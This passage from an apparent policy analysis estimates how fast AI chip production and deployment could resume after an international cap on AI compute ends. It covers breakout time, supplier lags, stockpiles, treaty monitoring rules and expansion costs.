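| Selling chipmaking equipment | Needs the consent of both the United States and China |

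The optional limit would let companies replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not stockpile chips. Scher and colleagues decided against banning all new AI chips because the chips have safe uses. *Article VIII*, a treaty clause on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by two MIRI researchers, would restrict research on better ways to make AI chips.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, calls for a temporary US-China pause in frontier AI research, according to Semafor. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the dates of the pause as 2035 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* explains that chip production would continue, with auditors in the factories to make sure that new chips go to inspected data centres. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy computing hardware that the other had built since the deal began, for example with kill switches, according to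 *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party would need to regain a restricted capability once it stopped complying. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the former Iran deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay, proposes designing an AI pause so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI systems to gravely dangerous ones. The target is that long so that the true figure would still be at least a year if the estimate were badly wrong.

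The essay treats chips and models as partial substitutes. A pause that allows a weaker model but twice as many chips might have about the same breakout time as one that allows a stronger model.

Breakout time can be much shorter than the time chip suppliers need to respond, because a party that already owns enough chips doesn't have to buy any. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its maximum speed could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours. A run a thousand times larger would take about eight months, so more chips would make a real difference only for runs of roughly that size.

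### Estimates for three starting states

The table shows how many months pass after the cap ends before buyers have additional machines running. It assumes suppliers know the end date, so there is no recognition lag, but order nothing in advance.

| Starting state | First additional machines | Larger response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only training limited, chips and factories untouched | 7 to 18 | 16 to 25 for supply to double |
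| Lines running slowly | 7 to 11 | 7 to 11 for a return to full output |
| Lines idle | 11 to 26 | 13 to 26 for a return to full output |
| Lines dismantled or never built, equipment makers and expertise intact | 32 to 50 | 44 to 71 for a new logic fab at full output |
| Equipment makers and expertise lost too | More than 60 | Possibly more than 120 |

These ranges are rough because they apply lags from 2022 to 2025 to conditions that didn't exist then. They become less reliable further down the table.

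### Only training limited

If a cap applied only to training, AI companies could switch chips from serving customers to training almost immediately after it ended. They would probably have many more chips than when the cap began. If the stock kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6 times a year, it would be 6.8 times as large after a two-year cap.

Gan models how this growth affects an agreement to pause AI development. One country stops, while a rival six months behind continues in secret. At the start of the pause, the rival needs 12 months to catch up. Two years later it needs only 5.74 months, because it has more computing power. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, when the burden of deterring a secret advance outweighs either country's gain from cooperating. The inputs are hypothetical, not estimates of real capabilities. Gan assumes that computing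 power doubles every six months. At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, it would double about every nine months, so the real catch-up time might shrink more slowly.

If companies then wanted new chips faster than suppliers were making them, they would face largely the same delays as in 2023. If packaging lines had spare capacity, the first additional machines could be in use in 7 to 11 months. Making the accelerators would take 4 to 8 of those months, depending on whether memory was in stock, and going from sale to use would take the other 3. If the lines were already full, new equipment would take 7 to 13 months to start producing, and its output would take another 5 months to reach working machines, for a total of 12 to 18 months.

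Doubling supply would take 16 to 25 months if packaging were the limit again. The lower figure assumes that TSMC commits immediately and doubles its capacity in 11 months. The higher figure assumes that deciding and expanding take 20 months in total. Both include five months for delivery and assume that TSMC has empty clean rooms, as it did in 2023. If TSMC had to build a packaging plant, the first additional machines would take 33 to 50 months, based on the Chiayi plant.

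A shortage of logic wafers would cause a similar delay. A new fab takes two to three years to build, and turning its wafers into working machines takes another eight to ten months, for a total of 32 to 46 months.

### Lines kept but slowed or idle

If a yearly production limit kept output below capacity, factories would still have their staff, suppliers and working equipment. Suppliers could start more wafers on the day the limit ended and deliver the first additional machines 7 to 11 months later. Something similar happened in 2023, when Nvidia's sales more than doubled before most of the new packaging lines existed.

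Fully idle lines would need restarting first. A fire at the Japanese chipmaker Renesas gives a rough idea of how long this takes. The fire stopped production in one building of its Naka plant on 19 March 2021. Renesas restarted production on 17 April and returned to its earlier capacity on 24 June, 97 days after the fire.

Renesas had to replace burned machines and clean the building, which the owner of a carefully mothballed line wouldn't have to do. But Renesas still had its workers, suppliers, customers and chip designs, and its stoppage lasted weeks rather than years. It also had only one building to repair, whereas many factories might compete for the same technicians and spare parts after a cap ends. One to three months is therefore an optimistic estimate for restarting an AI chip line after a long cap.

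The lower end of the range for idle lines adds the one month Renesas took to restart to the 10 to 11 months needed to make new accelerators from scratch and deploy them. The upper end assumes owners have to replace essential machines, which could take 10 to 12 months to arrive and another one to three months to install and qualify.

The memory slump is a less encouraging comparison for a quick restart, because SK Hynix planned to use its idle equipment for newer processes. A company can't simply switch an idle line back on after moving its machines elsewhere.

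### Lines dismantled or never built

If a cap blocked new factories but left old ones running, suppliers would need the same 32 to 50 months as after a training-only cap with no spare clean rooms or logic capacity. If governments had also dismantled the old factories, the first new ones would take two to three years to build. Working machines would take another 10 to 11 months, because suppliers would have no memory chips in stock, and full output would take one to two years longer. Both estimates assume that equipment makers could supply every factory at once, which is doubtful if they had lost most of their business during the cap.

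The wait would be much longer if the equipment makers had closed and engineers had forgotten how to run the processes. TSMC estimates that it needs five to seven years to bring a new process to high output, even with experienced staff and working suppliers. Scher and colleagues say it might take a country "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure if existing chips and the supply chain were decommissioned. They don't show how they reached this figure, but it is plausible given TSMC's estimate.

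### What could make the response faster

If suppliers knew when a cap would end, they could expand before then. Finke warns that AI developers could do this if they were confident that governments wouldn't renew an agreement. In the 27-month example for 2023, noticing the demand and deciding to expand took 6.6 months. To double supply by the day the cap ended, suppliers would have to start 16 to 25 months earlier. TSMC doubled its packaging capacity much faster the second time than the first, which suggests that ordering ahead helps.

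Suppliers might not trust an end date, though. Finke recommends that the limits run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing them. Companies would therefore know when the review was due but not its result. TSMC hesitated to build logic fabs for demand it could already see, and it would have even more reason to hesitate if demand depended on a future political decision. AI companies could take on some of this risk by paying in advance, as Nvidia has done.

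A sudden withdrawal would give suppliers much less warning. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. Four months might be enough to prepare a building for chips a country already owns, but making an accelerator from scratch takes seven to eight months.

Stored parts could greatly increase chip output after a cap ends. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that US government sources put one year's production capacity for Huawei's AI chips at 200,000. Other estimates reach 700,000 or more because they include logic dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through other companies. If both figures are right, stored dies could raise output at least 3.5-fold without a new fab. China has also stockpiled HBM. MIRI's draft would make such stockpiles harder to build by tracking chips from the factory to the data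 centre.

Governments could also give AI chips priority over other products. AI companies used only about 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so AI chips could displace many phone and computer chips. Priority would help less with packaging and HBM, which already go mostly to AI. We can't tell from 2023 how much time priority would save, because Nvidia and its suppliers were expanding as ordinary businesses. Japan's government asked equipment makers to help Renesas repair its Naka plant, but there is no similar repair without such help to compare it with.

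### What could make it slower

During a long cap, people who know how to build and run chip factories could leave for other work. TSMC's first Arizona fab was late partly because the company couldn't find enough skilled installers, even during normal growth. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt also found that a shortage of skilled people limits how much AI chip manufacturing can grow over a decade. They still considered a significant expansion plausible, and they weren't studying a restart after a cap.

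Machines might also deteriorate without maintenance. Rhodium Group notes that foreign equipment makers still service machines that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC relies on to make advanced chips. If equipment makers shrank during a cap, even intact machines could be hard to repair. But neither SMIC's reliance on foreign servicing nor the Naka fire shows how many machines would fail after several idle years.

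The evidence for a lack of spare logic capacity is better, since TSMC had room for AI orders in 2023 but no longer did by late 2025. If a cap ended while phones and ordinary servers were selling well, there would be less capacity for AI chips unless AI companies outbid other customers or governments intervened.

Chip designers might also have no up-to-date product, as with Micron in 2023, when it was still developing its HBM3E. Even a small design error can delay a new chip, and one delayed Nvidia's Blackwell by three months. Designers could avoid much of this delay by restarting production of an old design, as long as they still had the masks and a factory that could run the process. The chips would be less powerful, so the same number would add less computing power.

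Monitoring might continue after the training limit ended. MIRI's draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the treaty's technical body has to approve each transfer. The notice period alone would add little delay. The rule on equipment sales matters more because it would let either the United States or China block an expansion completely. No agreement like this has operated yet, so there are no measured delays.

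### What it costs to expand quickly

*GATE* calculates the rising cost of rapid expansion with this formula, in simplified notation:

C = Q ÷ (χaH) × [(1 + aBH ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

C is the yearly spending an expansion requires, and B is what the expansion would cost if suppliers could expand at any speed without extra expense. Q is the existing stock of computing power, H is the computing power a dollar buys, and a sets how soon costs begin to rise.

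The exponent χ (chi) controls how steeply costs rise with speed. If χ is 1, C equals B, so hurrying adds no cost. The table shows C as a multiple of B, using *a* = 1 year as an example.

| Computing power added in a year, relative to the existing stock | Cost multiple if χ is 2 | Cost multiple if χ is 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 200% | 2.0 | 10 |

With an exponent of 4, adding 200% costs about 5.3 times as much in total as adding 100%. Doubling the speed multiplies the total cost by nearly 16 only at very high speeds.

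*GATE* justifies exponents above 2 by citing the cost and construction time of fabs and the difficulty of producing specialised equipment quickly. These facts show that expansion is slow, but not how much it would cost to speed it up.

Nvidia's sales offer a rough test. Buyers added computing power equal to about 64% of the average installed stock in 2023 and 96% in 2024. With an exponent of 4 and *a* set to one year, the faster pace should have raised the cost of computing power by 47% if the hardware hadn't improved. Nvidia's data-centre revenue per H100 equivalent instead fell about 15%, from roughly $45,000 to $39,000.

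The fall doesn't disprove the assumption, because hardware that delivered about 73% more computing power per dollar would have cancelled out the higher cost. The move from A100s to H100s could explain part of such an improvement. Revenue also includes Nvidia's profit and its networking products. Estimating χ properly would require knowing how much more TSMC and the memory makers paid to expand faster. They don't publish this, so the record is consistent with many different exponents.

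The formula is also a poor guide to what happens when a cap ends, because it compares new computing power with the existing stock of chips, not with factory capacity. *GATE* assumes that 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If nobody made chips for five years, only about 22% would remain. The same delivery of new chips would then be 4.5 times as large relative to the stock, so the formula would give it a far higher cost even if every factory were ready to restart.

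### Would slow supply make the end of a cap manageable?

People who see slow supply as a safeguard can point to the long delays after factories close. Even idle lines would probably need most of a year to produce additional working machines, about the breakout time the Iran deal aimed for. Rebuilding would also be hard to hide, because only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. It produces about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each, according to *AI breakout time*, so governments would have relatively few sales to watch.

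This argument is much weaker if AI companies keep their chips. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that policies for building fabs take effect over a decade, so they would come too late to matter if AI advances quickly. Scher and colleagues want governments to find and monitor existing chips for a related reason. They expect new chips to become a growing share of the total, but the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

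Better algorithms could matter even more than stored chips. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. *GATE* cites studies in which this requirement halves every 9 to 16 months. In the 16 to 25 months that suppliers would need to double chip supply, better algorithms could reduce the computation needed by a factor of two to ten. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training.

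MIRI's draft restricts research on AI algorithms to prevent this. Even without those restrictions, a cap on computing power might slow progress, because researchers need chips to test many of their ideas. The estimates above come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so they may be too high for a world with few new chips.

Slow supply also wouldn't stop a race from resuming. *A short summary of AI 2040* says a complete pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, possibly leaving countries in a worse political situation than before.

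Effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) after a cap depends heavily on whether chip factories keep running during it. After a two-year cap on training only, with the chip stock growing at the recent rate and no limits on research, companies could have 19 to 61 times their original effective computing power on the day the cap ends, before suppliers respond. If chip production stopped for those two years, the stock would shrink to about 55% of its original size at *GATE*'s rate of depreciation. Effective computing power would be only 1.6 to 5 times its original level, even with the same progress in algorithms.
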